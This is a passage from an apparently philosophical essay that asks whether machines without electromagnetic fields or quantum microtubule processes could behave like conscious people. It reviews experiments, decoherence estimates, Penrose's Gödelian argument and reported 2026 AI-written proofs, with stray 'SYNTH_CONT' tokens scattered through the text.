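*A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) describes a 1951 test of an early field theory, which held that electric currents spreading through the cortex organise what an animal perceives. The psychologist Karl Lashley and his colleagues placed metal pins and strips of gold foil in the visual cortex of monkeys. Metal conducts much better than brain tissue, so it should have diverted the currents and distorted the field. The monkeys' vision seemed unaffected, and the team concluded that the currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

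A few years later, Roger Sperry and his colleagues put tantalum wires, and then mica plates, into the visual cortex of cats. Mica is an insulator, so it blocks currents that metal would divert. According to Poom, the mica studies also found minimal effects on behaviour. Hunt and MacIver, who favour field theories of consciousness, think that Lashley's experiment marginalised research on brain fields for decades.

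They argue that Lashley misunderstood the geometry of the field, which fills the whole tissue. Poom similarly suggests that the implants disturbed only waves near the surface, and that fields could still have influenced deeper structures such as the thalamus. These are fair points, because a strip of foil distorts the field mainly in its immediate surroundings, so nobody tested an animal whose brain had no field. But the experiments did test whether vision depends on the exact shape of the field in parts of the visual cortex, and it apparently doesn't for the tasks these animals performed. McFadden could answer that an animal can do a familiar task unconsciously, as the driver in his example changes gear. In that case the foil should have caused more trouble when the animal faced something new.

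Another of Poom's replies has larger consequences. Poom argues that the mica studies could not show whether the animals' experience had changed, because unconscious processing can support normal behaviour. It does so in blindsight, and when people guide their hands by sight without being aware of what they see.

This reply requires that behaviour can stay normal while experience changes, which is the supposed absurdity in the reductio. If a surgeon slid a mica plate into Ruth's brain, she might still tell the dentist that her tooth throbs, even though the plate had altered or abolished the throbbing. She would then be at least partly a functional zombie. A field theorist can accept this, and it is compatible with Pockett's theory. But McFadden can't use the reply and also insist that losing the conscious field would visibly change people's behaviour.

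Blindsight is also weak support for it. Patients with blindsight behave differently from people who see normally, most obviously by saying that they can't see. Blindsight shows that some visual skills survive without awareness, not that all of a person's behaviour could. Monkeys and cats can't report what they see, so the implants might have changed their experience in ways the tests missed. Testing people would leave less room for doubt. Poom holds that people's reports are a valid sign of awareness when they are attending to the stimulus. By that standard, if people with mica in their visual cortex said that everything looked the same, Poom should conclude that it did.

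### What weak fields do to neurons

An electric field of one volt per metre equals one millivolt per millimetre. If a pyramidal cell a millimetre long lies along such a field, the voltage outside it differs by about one millivolt between its ends. That is small compared with the tens of millivolts that a resting neuron usually needs to fire.

Even so, weak fields have effects. Hunt and MacIver say fields of 0.1 to 5 volts per metre can produce measurable changes in neurons. In the 1980s, researchers working with slices of hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, showed that the fields of active neurons could make other neurons fire without signals passing through synapses. Later, Frohlich and colleagues applied fields to slices of cortex and found that 0.5 volts per metre was enough to change the network's activity.

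Anastassiou and colleagues studied single neurons in slices of rat cortex. Fields of roughly natural strength changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than half a millivolt, but the neurons still tended to fire in step with the field, especially when it oscillated fewer than eight times a second.

In a 2019 experiment, researchers cut a slice of brain tissue in two. Slow waves of activity still crossed the cut when the pieces were 0.4 millimetres apart, too far for synapses or gap junctions to connect them. Activity can also spread through tissue after researchers block its synapses.

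These experiments show that fields affect firing, but not how much the effect matters in an awake brain with all its synapses working. Hunt and MacIver cite evidence that fields help form memory networks in living brains, but that evidence comes from recordings of working circuits, where a field's influence is hard to separate from that of the neurons producing it. Lacalli (2024) is more cautious, writing in *Mental causation* that nobody knows whether ephaptic coupling is a widespread influence on brain function.

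Suppose it is widespread. A double of Ruth that copied only her synapses would then fire differently from her, and after a while it would probably do different things. But Ruth herself would do different things if she had slept badly or drunk another coffee. To justify McFadden's prediction that people could easily tell the double from a person, the missing field would have to cause some recognisable failure, such as an inability to act deliberately. No experiment on slices could reveal such a failure. (Whether a computer could simply supply the field's effects is a separate matter.)

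### Fields applied from outside

Researchers can also apply weak fields to people's heads. Hunt and MacIver report that stimulation producing fields of 0.4 to 0.8 volts per metre in the brain can alter behaviour and cognition. One study used realistic models of 401 people's heads and found that such fields are about as strong as those the brain generates itself. So the brain's own fields could plausibly have effects of a similar size.

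Some of these studies bear more directly on experience because participants can report what they notice. Poom describes a study in which researchers influenced how people saw a display that could appear in either of two ways by applying currents at 40 cycles per second, out of phase with each other, over the visual areas. Other low-frequency fields made people see flashes or feel touches that had no outside cause. When researchers used rhythmic stimulation to control the brain's alpha rhythm, whether people detected a faint stimulus depended on when in the rhythm it appeared.

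These findings link fields with experience, but they can't show that the field is the experience. Any field strong enough to change what people report presumably does so by changing how their neurons fire, so someone who thinks that experience depends on firing would expect the same results. To distinguish the two views, researchers would need to change the field without changing the firing. But the person would then give the same report even if their experience had changed.

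### Why an effect on firing is not enough

Lacalli's thought experiment shows how a field could be useful to an animal without giving it any experience. In it, an animal has two parallel nerve pathways that produce similar behaviour. In one pathway, a cluster of neurons also generates a field that makes another cluster more or less likely to fire. If this improves the animal's behaviour, natural selection will strengthen the field's influence over many generations, until the field helps to control what the animal does and the other pathway hardly matters.

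Lacalli then supposes that some shapes of field are conscious sensations. If the field in the pathway has one of those shapes, the animal has a conscious reflex, and the sensation has physical effects because it is identical with the field. McFadden would welcome this result, but Lacalli points out that a field with no sensation might have worked just as well. The puzzle would disappear if every field above a certain strength were conscious, because no unconscious alternative could then have evolved, but the experiments on ephaptic coupling give no reason to believe this.

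An effect on neural firing is not enough to show that a substrate is conscious. Blood sugar and temperature also affect firing, and nobody concludes that experience consists of glucose or heat. A theorist who finds such an effect, from microtubules for example, still needs a reason to think that experience accompanies it.

Sometimes the two theories offer competing explanations of the same effect. The voltage at which neurons fire fluctuates rapidly in awake animals, in a way the standard model of the neuron doesn't predict. Some researchers have interpreted this as a sign of quantum coherence in microtubules, but Poom thinks ephaptic coupling is a more likely explanation.

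### How long a superposition could last

Microtubules affect behaviour in one way, since neurons use them as tracks to carry materials to their synapses. A double that lacked them would need some other transport system. Orch-OR requires much more than transport. Large superpositions in microtubules must last until they collapse by themselves, and the collapses must influence firing.

A superposition survives only while its surroundings carry away no information that distinguishes its alternatives. An ion that collides with the system, or is merely pulled by its electric field, carries away some of that information. Physicists call the resulting loss of superposition decoherence.

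The physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly it would happen. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, pictured a kink, a disturbance with about 1,000 units of charge that travels along a microtubule, and supposed that it was in two places at once. A nearby ion feels a slightly different pull from each place. This destroys the superposition after a time of about

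τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (Ngq²s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass and kT is the typical heat energy of a particle at temperature T. N is the number of charges in the superposition, q is the charge of an electron, g is the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, and s is the distance between the two places. Tegmark took both distances to be about the width of a microtubule, 24 nanometres, and calculated a time of about 10⁻¹³ seconds. For a whole neuron that was both firing and not firing, with a million sodium ions both inside and outside its membrane, he got 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Thinking and speaking take at least a hundredth of a second.

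*Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, accepted that whole neurons can't be in superposition but rejected Tegmark's calculation for microtubules. They said that Orch-OR involves superpositions of proteins, not kinks, and that the proteins' atomic nuclei shift by only about their own width. This makes the separation s about ten million times smaller, which alone would lengthen Tegmark's estimate of how long the superposition lasts to roughly a microsecond. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with a positive and a negative end, because surrounding ions largely screen its bare charge. With a further correction for the electrical properties of the surroundings, they got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, although heat ought to destroy them sooner.

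Even the revised time is at least 250 times too short for a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, Hagan and colleagues also suppose that a gel of the protein actin helps keep the water around the microtubules ordered, and that the cell's metabolism supplies energy fast enough to counter decoherence, as happens in a laser. The newer version of Orch-OR, in which a superposition might last only 10⁻⁸ seconds, doesn't need this extra time. But it requires superpositions across about a billion neurons, and by Tegmark's formula, the more charges a superposition contains, the sooner it disappears.

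Later calculations haven't settled the matter. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10⁻⁹ seconds if the microtubule interacts with ions as a charge, but only 10⁻¹⁶ seconds if it interacts as a dipole, which is worse for Orch-OR than Tegmark's figure. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees with Tegmark and considers large-scale coherence in the brain very implausible. The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, who defends Orch-OR, objects in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, a state that living tissue reaches only when it dies. Wiest also mentions a later study that allowed for a supply of energy and concluded that the brain is too cold for the kind of quantum state he has in mind. He replies that the study modelled simple chains, not tubes.

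Tegmark also argued that finding a well-protected quantum process in the brain wouldn't help. To produce thoughts and actions, the process would have to communicate with neurons, which lose their own superpositions almost instantly, and this communication would destroy its superposition too. Hameroff and Penrose can answer that the microtubules communicate with the rest of the neuron only before the superposition forms and after it collapses. This is consistent, but it means that the same structure must repeatedly switch between being well insulated from the neuron and being able to control it.

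### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

Experiments on microtubules have found effects that may well be quantum. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and then emits light. In superradiance, many molecules share the absorbed energy and emit light together, faster and more brightly than they would alone. In 2024 Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. *Conscious active inference II* (Wiest and Puniani, 2025) calls the evidence decisive and stresses that the effect grew stronger in larger structures, although one might expect a larger quantum system to be more fragile.

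In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, Echternach (2026) separates what the team measured from what it inferred. The team measured the quantum yield, the number of photons emitted per photon absorbed, and found it was higher in assembled microtubules than in single tubulins or free tryptophan. It inferred superradiance from how the yield changed with size. Echternach, who hopes to find quantum coherence in microtubules, notes that two other reviews from 2026 leave open whether classical physics could explain the measurements. He also says researchers still need to measure decoherence times in microtubules directly.

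When a tryptophan absorbs light, the energy can hop to its neighbours. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, Kalra and colleagues found that the energy travelled an average of 6.6 nanometres along microtubules in solution. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane, reductions of about 15 and 12 per cent.

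If the quantum interpretation is right, these effects are still far from what Orch-OR needs. The energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin protein, which is about 8 nanometres, while the theory requires a single quantum state spanning thousands of neurons. The experimenters also supplied the light. The measurements do not show that these effects influence neuronal firing, and because they were made on microtubules in a dish, they provide no evidence about experience.

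Other experiments do concern firing. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group grew networks of neurons in culture, stimulated the microtubules at their resonant frequencies, and reported that this changed the activity of the cell membranes. The group also found that very fast oscillations in microtubules predicted firing, even in other neurons, better than membrane voltages did. Penrose needs evidence of this kind to show that a double without collapses would behave differently. But a vibration can influence firing without being in a superposition, and Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, say that other researchers still need to establish whether these effects are reliable and whether they meet Orch-OR's quantum conditions in an intact brain.

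### Rats that took longer to go under

Hameroff has long suspected that anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by acting on microtubules. If so, a drug that binds to microtubules might interfere with the gas's effect. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in eight male rats, carried out in Wiest's laboratory.

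The researchers put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and turned it on its back. They counted it as unconscious when it failed to get all four paws back on the floor within 30 seconds. They ran this test several times before giving the rat epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued testing for up to 22 days afterwards. The people timing the rats didn't know when each rat had received the drug.

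After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer than before. The averages differed by nearly two standard deviations (Cohen's d = 1.9), which is a large effect by the usual standards.

The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it. Rats may develop a tolerance to isoflurane, and the later sessions were also closer together. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. They considered even that figure too high, because the underlying estimate did not differ significantly from zero. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the whole effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and tolerance might explain nearly all of that range. In four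 other rats that never received the drug, the time to lose consciousness also rose by 69 seconds over about ten weeks. A larger study that randomly assigned rats to the drug or a placebo would be much more convincing.

A study of mice did use separate groups, and its results were mixed. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) gave 12 mice a closely related drug, epothilone D, every day for two weeks. These mice needed less isoflurane, with half of them losing the righting reflex at 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for mice given salt water. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, had almost the same effect. Paclitaxel, which stabilises them but gets into the brain poorly, made mice slightly more resistant. The drug most like the one in the rat study therefore had the opposite effect, so it is hard to see how this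 study broadly replicated the rat result, as Ma and Wang say it did. But the species, doses and tests differed, so this study doesn't refute the rat study either. Together, the two studies suggest that drugs acting on microtubules can change an animal's sensitivity to isoflurane, but nobody can yet predict in which direction.

If isoflurane does work partly through microtubules, then microtubules are linked with the loss of consciousness, but the link need not involve quantum effects. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an anaesthetic could disturb transport inside the neuron and so weaken its synapses, though they point to evidence that isoflurane affects synapses by other routes. An anaesthetised rat also stops moving, which is how the researchers know that the gas has worked. Anaesthesia takes away behaviour and experience together, as the removal of Searle's process x does, so it can't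 show whether a double could keep one without the other.

Experiments with xenon hint more directly at a quantum influence. Xenon is an anaesthetic gas with several isotopes, which are chemically almost identical but differ in nuclear spin, a quantum property of the nucleus. In mice, isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than those without. Wiest takes this as support for a quantum theory of consciousness. Ma and Wang note that the difference might instead come from the effect of spin on ordinary chemical reactions, which requires neither microtubules nor large-scale entanglement.

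### Entanglement in a brain scanner

In 2022 Kerskens and López-Pérez claimed to have found signs of entanglement in living human brains. Ordinary MRI measures the combined magnetism of nuclear spins, mostly those of hydrogen in water. Kerskens and López-Pérez designed a scan that was supposed to suppress the ordinary signals, but they still saw small signals in time with the heartbeat in awake people. These signals faded when people fell asleep, and later work found that the signals correlated with performance on memory tests. Kerskens and López-Pérez argued that only an entangled process in the brain could have produced them.

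If that is right, it would be the first evidence linking a large quantum state with human consciousness. But Warren, a specialist in magnetic resonance, has argued that the heartbeat moves blood and brain tissue in ways that could imitate the signal, and that small changes to the scan settings can create or remove such signals. Wiest objects that Warren offered no classical explanation, though pulsation and flow are at least candidates. Kerskens and López-Pérez maintain that they controlled for these effects. According to Ma and Wang, nobody had published an independent replication as of April 2026. The signals also come from water, so even a confirmed result would not show whether microtubules were involved.

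Ma and Wang assess quantum theories by whether their physics could work in a brain, whether experiments could test them, and whether they explain why a quantum process should be an experience. They conclude that no current theory convincingly meets all three standards. Orch-OR does fairly well on testing, since it makes definite predictions about anaesthetics. It does worse at explaining experience. Even if someone recorded an orchestrated collapse in Ruth's brain at the moment her tooth throbbed, the theory does not explain why that collapse should feel like toothache rather than the smell of coffee.

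## Could a computer reproduce everything a conscious person does?

Suppose experiments eventually show that the brain's electromagnetic field, or collapses in its microtubules, greatly affect when neurons fire. A computer may be able to calculate that effect and add it to a double of Ruth that lacks the field or the collapses. The double could then do everything Ruth does and still lack whatever the theory says she needs to feel her toothache.

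### Copying an effect without its cause

This copying argument has four steps.

1. The substrate changes the firing of Ruth's neurons by some amount.
2. That amount is computable, so a step-by-step procedure can work it out from the state of her brain.
3. A machine without the substrate can follow the procedure and change its own signals by the same amount.
4. So a double without the substrate can match Ruth neuron by neuron, even though the substrate affects what she does.

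Consider a neuron whose membrane is 10 millivolts short of the voltage at which it fires. Signals from other neurons raise the voltage by 1 millivolt every millisecond, so without any field the neuron fires after 10 milliseconds. If the field adds a steady half a millivolt, the other neurons have to supply only 9.5 millivolts, and the neuron fires after 9.5 milliseconds. In general, the time to fire is

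t = (D − f) / r

where D is the distance from the firing voltage, f is the field's contribution and r is the rate at which the other signals raise the voltage. A chip that left out f would fire half a millisecond late. A chip with the right value of f fires on time, whether the value came from a field or from a calculation.

In textbook physics, a current I that flows out of a cell into the surrounding fluid changes the voltage at a distance d by about I / (4πσd), where σ is the conductivity of the tissue, roughly 0.3 siemens per metre. One nanoampere at a tenth of a millimetre gives about 2.7 microvolts, so 200 such currents would give about half a millivolt. Currents flowing back into cells count as negative. At every moment, the program adds up the contributions at several points along each neuron and calculates how far they shift its membrane voltage.

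Small errors are inevitable, and if the brain is a chaotic system, they will grow until the double says something Ruth would not have said. Penrose pointed out in 1990 that chaos doesn't make a system non-computable. In practice it adds something like a random element, and he didn't think a brain could make any special use of that. The double would differ from Ruth in roughly the way she would have differed from herself if a few molecules had been elsewhere that morning.

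### What the field theorist can say

Searle can accept the copying argument, since he already grants that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. Pockett can accept it too if the conscious field has no effect on neural firing, because then there is no effect to copy. The argument is a bigger problem for McFadden, who answered the reductio by predicting that a machine without the field would be a recognisable automaton. The copying argument describes how engineers could avoid that result.

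A computer could probably simulate the physics in McFadden's electromagnetic field theory. In 2025 he said that, unlike quantum theories of consciousness, his theory requires no exotic states of matter, only interacting classical electromagnetic fields. Such fields obey Maxwell's equations, which even Penrose considers "presumably computable". Pour-El and Richards found some exceptions, but these arise only when the starting conditions are not smooth, and Penrose doubts that they matter physically.

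The remaining issues are the amount of computation and its speed. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a program that calculated the influence of each one on every other would have to handle more than 7 × 10²¹ pairs at each step. To keep up with a conversation, it would need thousands of steps a second. But programmers can treat a distant group of neurons as a single source, and well-known methods that do this make the work grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square.

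Arguing that functional zombies would need too much computing power still leaves them possible. It also makes the reply to the reductio depend on how much computing power is practical, which is an odd thing for a theory of consciousness to rely on.

### Simulating a quantum brain

If the brain uses quantum effects, simulating it becomes far harder but remains possible in principle under standard quantum mechanics. Maudlin describes a simulation of Penrose's own brain. A computer stores the quantum state of every particle and updates it using Schrödinger's equation, with random collapses added according to an existing theory by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. The programmers simulate a mathematical question arriving at the auditory nerves, then work out what words the simulated signals to the voice box would produce. Maudlin sees no reason why these answers should differ in kind from Penrose's.

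In his 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to Penrose, Aaronson defends the mainstream view that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process.

Quantum physics does limit copying in another way, because the no-cloning theorem implies that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and keep the original. If Ruth's choices depend on the exact quantum state of her brain, engineers can't guarantee that a double would make the same choices, or even that it would have the same probabilities of making them. Aaronson takes seriously the idea that consciousness requires details that nobody can copy. But the reductio needs only a machine that behaves like some possible conscious person and has no experience, not a copy of Ruth in particular.

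A theorist can block the copying argument in principle only by denying step 2, and Penrose is the only one of these theorists who does. Maudlin shows that random collapses would not help him. If mathematicians' conclusions depended on the random timing of collapses, mathematicians would disagree with one another at random. If their conclusions didn't depend on the timing, a computable theory of collapse would work just as well as Penrose's. So Penrose needs the non-computable collapses that he hopes a future theory will describe, and his main reason for expecting them comes from mathematical logic.

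### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Some computations never stop. A program that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, and anyone who understands even numbers can see this without running it. Penrose asks whether mathematicians recognise that a computation will never stop by following an algorithm, a fixed procedure that a computer could follow.

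In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose uses a version that goes back to Alan Turing. Let C_q(n) be the computation that program number q performs on the number n. Suppose that an algorithm A, given q and n, stops only when it has concluded that C_q(n) never stops. A is "sound" if every such conclusion is correct.

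1. When q and n are the same number, A is performing a computation on the single number n. Some program on the list does exactly this. Call it number k, so that A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
2. Now let n be k. Then A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
3. If A(k, k) stopped, A would have established that C_k(k) never stops. But they are the same computation, so it would both stop and never stop.
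4. Therefore, if A is sound, C_k(k) never stops and A can never establish that it doesn't.

Someone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and learn something that A cannot establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound.

His critics mostly accept this much. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, lists technical errors in Penrose's account of the logic but doesn't think they undermine the argument by themselves. The critics dispute what follows, because mathematicians might be using an algorithm that is unsound, or one that is sound but that nobody can recognise as sound. Gödel was more cautious than Penrose. Feferman quotes his 1951 conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number equations.

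Penrose finds the idea of an unrecognisable algorithm incredible. In 1990 he argued that mathematicians must share their methods, because they can convince one another, and that they can reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious. It would be strange if all this depended on rules too obscure for anyone to check. In 1996 he added that natural selection could hardly have produced such an algorithm, because skill in advanced logic was no use to our remote ancestors. A general capacity for understanding would have been useful to them, and he thinks this capacity can't be computational.

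Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no, rather than the tidy list of axioms and rules that Penrose pictures. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by looking at them that they were sound. This seems right, because a mathematician can check every line of a proof without being able to check the brain processes that make each line look obvious to her.

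Aaronson reports that in 2016 Penrose suggested dropping the argument from Gödel's theorem and relying on the one from evolution. Aaronson replied that claims about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology.

### Certainty about one's own reasoning

Penrose has a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Chalmers thinks it is the better one and sets it out roughly as follows. Suppose that a mathematician's methods are exactly those of some system F. She reasons:

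1. If I am F, then F is sound, because my methods are sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra statement "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
3. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. (This is a statement that F′ cannot prove if it is consistent, like the one about C_k(k) above.)
4. But on the supposition that I am F, I have just used only the resources of F′ to establish the very statement that F′ cannot prove.
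5. So I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other system.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the mathematician's certainty that her methods are sound. He shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if she is not a computer. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G". She can reason that if she believed G, she would also believe that she believed it, and her beliefs would contradict each other. She is certain that they don't, so she concludes that she doesn't believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so she now believes G, and her beliefs contradict each other.

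Penrose replies by restricting the mathematician to statements that some computation never stops, which are all his argument needs. He imagines a reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no others. It can trust itself without contradiction because it never has to assert Chalmers's sentence about belief, which is not of this kind. But Penrose's reasoner is right by definition, and it doesn't follow that human mathematicians can be certain of their own soundness, even about such statements.

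There is good reason to doubt that mathematicians can see that their axioms are consistent. In a commentary published with Penrose's 1990 article, the logician George Boolos discussed ZF, a set of axioms in which mathematicians can express almost all of their subject. They believe that ZF is consistent, but Boolos denied that anyone can see that it is. Gottlob Frege was similarly confident in his own axioms until June 1902, when a letter from Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. According to Boolos, people can see only that the Gödel sentence of ZF is true *if* ZF is consistent.

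A computer can also prove that conditional statement. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, points out that a program can construct the Gödel sentence of its own axioms and add it to them. Penrose's side can reply that the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence, and that the program's method of adding them must fail at some point. But to go beyond that point, a person has to solve increasingly technical problems about infinite sequences, and McCarthy finds it implausible that human thought depends on solving them. He also suspects that Penrose feels superior to machines because Penrose allows himself kinds of reasoning that he denies them, such as reasoning about theories in general and provisionally accepting the simplest explanation.

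Aaronson is similarly unsure which formal systems are consistent. He is nearly certain about the usual axioms of arithmetic, thinks that ZF seems consistent, and has no idea about some stronger systems. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a program from using the same fallible guesswork he does. If Penrose's supporters answer that people "really see" the truth of the axioms while the program only says that it does, Aaronson thinks they might as well appeal to the experience of tasting a strawberry. They would also be giving up the claim that no program could behave exactly like a mathematician, since a program could do so while only saying that it saw the truth.

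### Mathematicians who make mistakes

McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, instead denies that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody published the error in it for 11 years. McDermott doubts that published mathematics has ever been free of contradictions.

He adds that people confuse two senses in which a computer is a "formal system". It moves from one internal state to the next by strict rules, so it is consistent in that sense, but the sentences it prints can still contradict each other. Anyone can write a program that responds to every statement P by printing "P and not-P". So if someone convinced McDermott that a program exactly described his mind, he would still have no reason to think that its conclusions were always true, and Penrose's argument could not begin.

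Penrose replies that such mistakes are correctable. He is concerned with what mathematicians could in principle establish, and he asks how a computational being could recognise and strive for an ideal that is beyond computation. He also imagines robot mathematicians that put a star (the one in McDermott's title) on the statements they consider unassailable. He argues that if wrongly starred statements are rare and random, one could run many copies of a robot and keep only the statements that most copies star. This would be a known procedure that the robots trust, and Gödel's theorem would apply to it.

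McDermott objects that mathematicians depend on teachers and colleagues, so each copy would need a simulated world to grow up in, and nobody would have reason to regard billions of simulated worlds as a sound method of proof. The appeal to an ideal is also weak. A program can find and correct errors in its earlier work by the same methods that people use, and neither people nor machines need to be able to reach a standard to get closer to it.

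### From mathematics to behaviour

Even if Penrose were right about mathematical understanding, he would still have to show that it depends on physics a computer can't simulate. Maudlin compares the brain with the solar system. A computer can calculate the planets' orbits, although the planets themselves don't calculate anything. Similarly, mathematicians might understand things without following any algorithm, even if the physical events in their brains are computable. A program that simulated Penrose's brain would track particles rather than prove theorems, and it would be too long for him to read in his lifetime, let alone prove sound.

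Also, no finite record of behaviour could prove that a person was doing something non-computable, because some program can produce the same record. Ruth, for example, will say a finite number of things in her life, and some program prints exactly those words in that order.

Penrose calls this "a very odd line of reasoning". Astronomers have only a finite number of observations of the planets, and a program could print those too, yet astronomers still learn about the laws of motion from them. Physicists learned that Newton's laws are deterministic by testing the theory in other ways and then accepting what follows from it, and he expects them to learn about non-computability in the same way. He admits he is at a disadvantage because nobody has discovered the non-computable theory yet. He also objects that a machine with stored answers to every possible conversation would need exponentially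 more memory than the person it imitated, and that whoever chose the right answers would need understanding.

These are reasonable replies to the idea of a machine that only recites stored answers, but they turn Penrose's claim about behaviour into a practical one. Some program could match everything Ruth does in her lifetime, so the question is whether people could build a machine that does so without storing the answers in advance. Evidence about real computers is directly relevant to that question.

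### What Penrose and McFadden expected of computers

In 1996 Penrose was still sceptical that computers could pass the Turing test, and wrote that "sensitive enough questioning" would in most cases eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue with a robot mathematician, which goes mad when it grasps the argument from Gödel's theorem. Penrose explained that he didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could talk this fluently, and that he had assumed otherwise only to derive a contradiction.

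He expected the gap to be clearest in mathematics. Feferman rejects the argument from Gödel's theorem but agrees that machines cannot have the understanding that mathematicians use to find proofs.

McFadden makes a broader prediction, arguing in 2025 that general intelligence is "the gift of consciousness" and that only conscious AI will achieve it. On his theory, unconscious processing can handle many specialised tasks at once but can't form complex, integrated concepts. One of his examples is the war poet Wilfred Owen's line that red lips are not as red as the stones "kissed by the English dead". McFadden thought a computer would probably take this as a remark about shades of red and miss the reference to the young men who will never kiss their lovers. Another example is freeing a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle wheel.

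Language models can now explain Owen's line, including the lovers, and give sensible advice about the rope. Untangling a real rope with robot hands is harder than giving advice, so the second example still has some force. But computers now routinely hold fluent conversations, which Penrose thought was out of reach.

### The mathematical record of 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The result implies that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, when the grid is large.

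Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that he wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that it is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof.

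Penrose could say that the understanding behind this proof was Alpöge's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert. But the same report contrasts it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Penrose also cannot treat such proofs as answers that a programmer with understanding stored in advance, because nobody had the answers. The models did learn from human mathematics, as human mathematicians also do.

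The results are awkward for McFadden too. *Quanta* quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A contribution to such a proof is hard to describe as specialised processing that can't combine complex ideas. McFadden could still hold that people use their conscious field for this kind of work while computers do it another way. But he would then have less reason to expect a person's double without the field to behave differently from that person.

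No machine yet does everything that Ruth does, so there may still be a gap between what unconscious machines and conscious people can do. Computers' inability to converse or find deep proofs once looked like evidence of such a gap, but they can now do both. Anyone who still predicts that unconscious machines will always fall short needs other evidence.

A machine proof of a single theorem does not affect the formal argument from Gödel's theorem. Penrose noted in 1990 that for any particular computation, some algorithm correctly answers whether it stops, since either one that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" will be right. He claimed that no single algorithm captures everything mathematicians could in principle establish. The Riemann hypothesis is the kind of statement his argument covers, because mathematicians have long known that it is equivalent to the statement that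 a certain computation never stops. But Lean works from fixed axioms, and Gödel's theorem allows a machine to prove theorems from fixed axioms.

If Lean's axioms are consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that Lean cannot prove their consistency from those axioms alone. Humans have not overcome this limit either. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that two of the checkers come with a proof that they can never accept a false proof, but that proof depends on set theory. Mathematicians trust it because they trust set theory, which is the position Boolos described in 1990.

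## Replacing a brain's neurons one at a time

If the copying argument is right, chips could do everything that Ruth's neurons do, down to the timing of each signal. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that such chips would also preserve her experience. He asks what a person would feel when only some of their neurons had been replaced with chips. Pylyshyn and Searle had described similar operations, but Chalmers specifies more strictly what the chips must do.

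### What the chips must preserve

Chalmers argues that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, a principle he calls organisational invariance. To describe a system's organisation, one lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It doesn't matter what the parts are made of. The two systems must also be in matching states, since a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of one who is awake.

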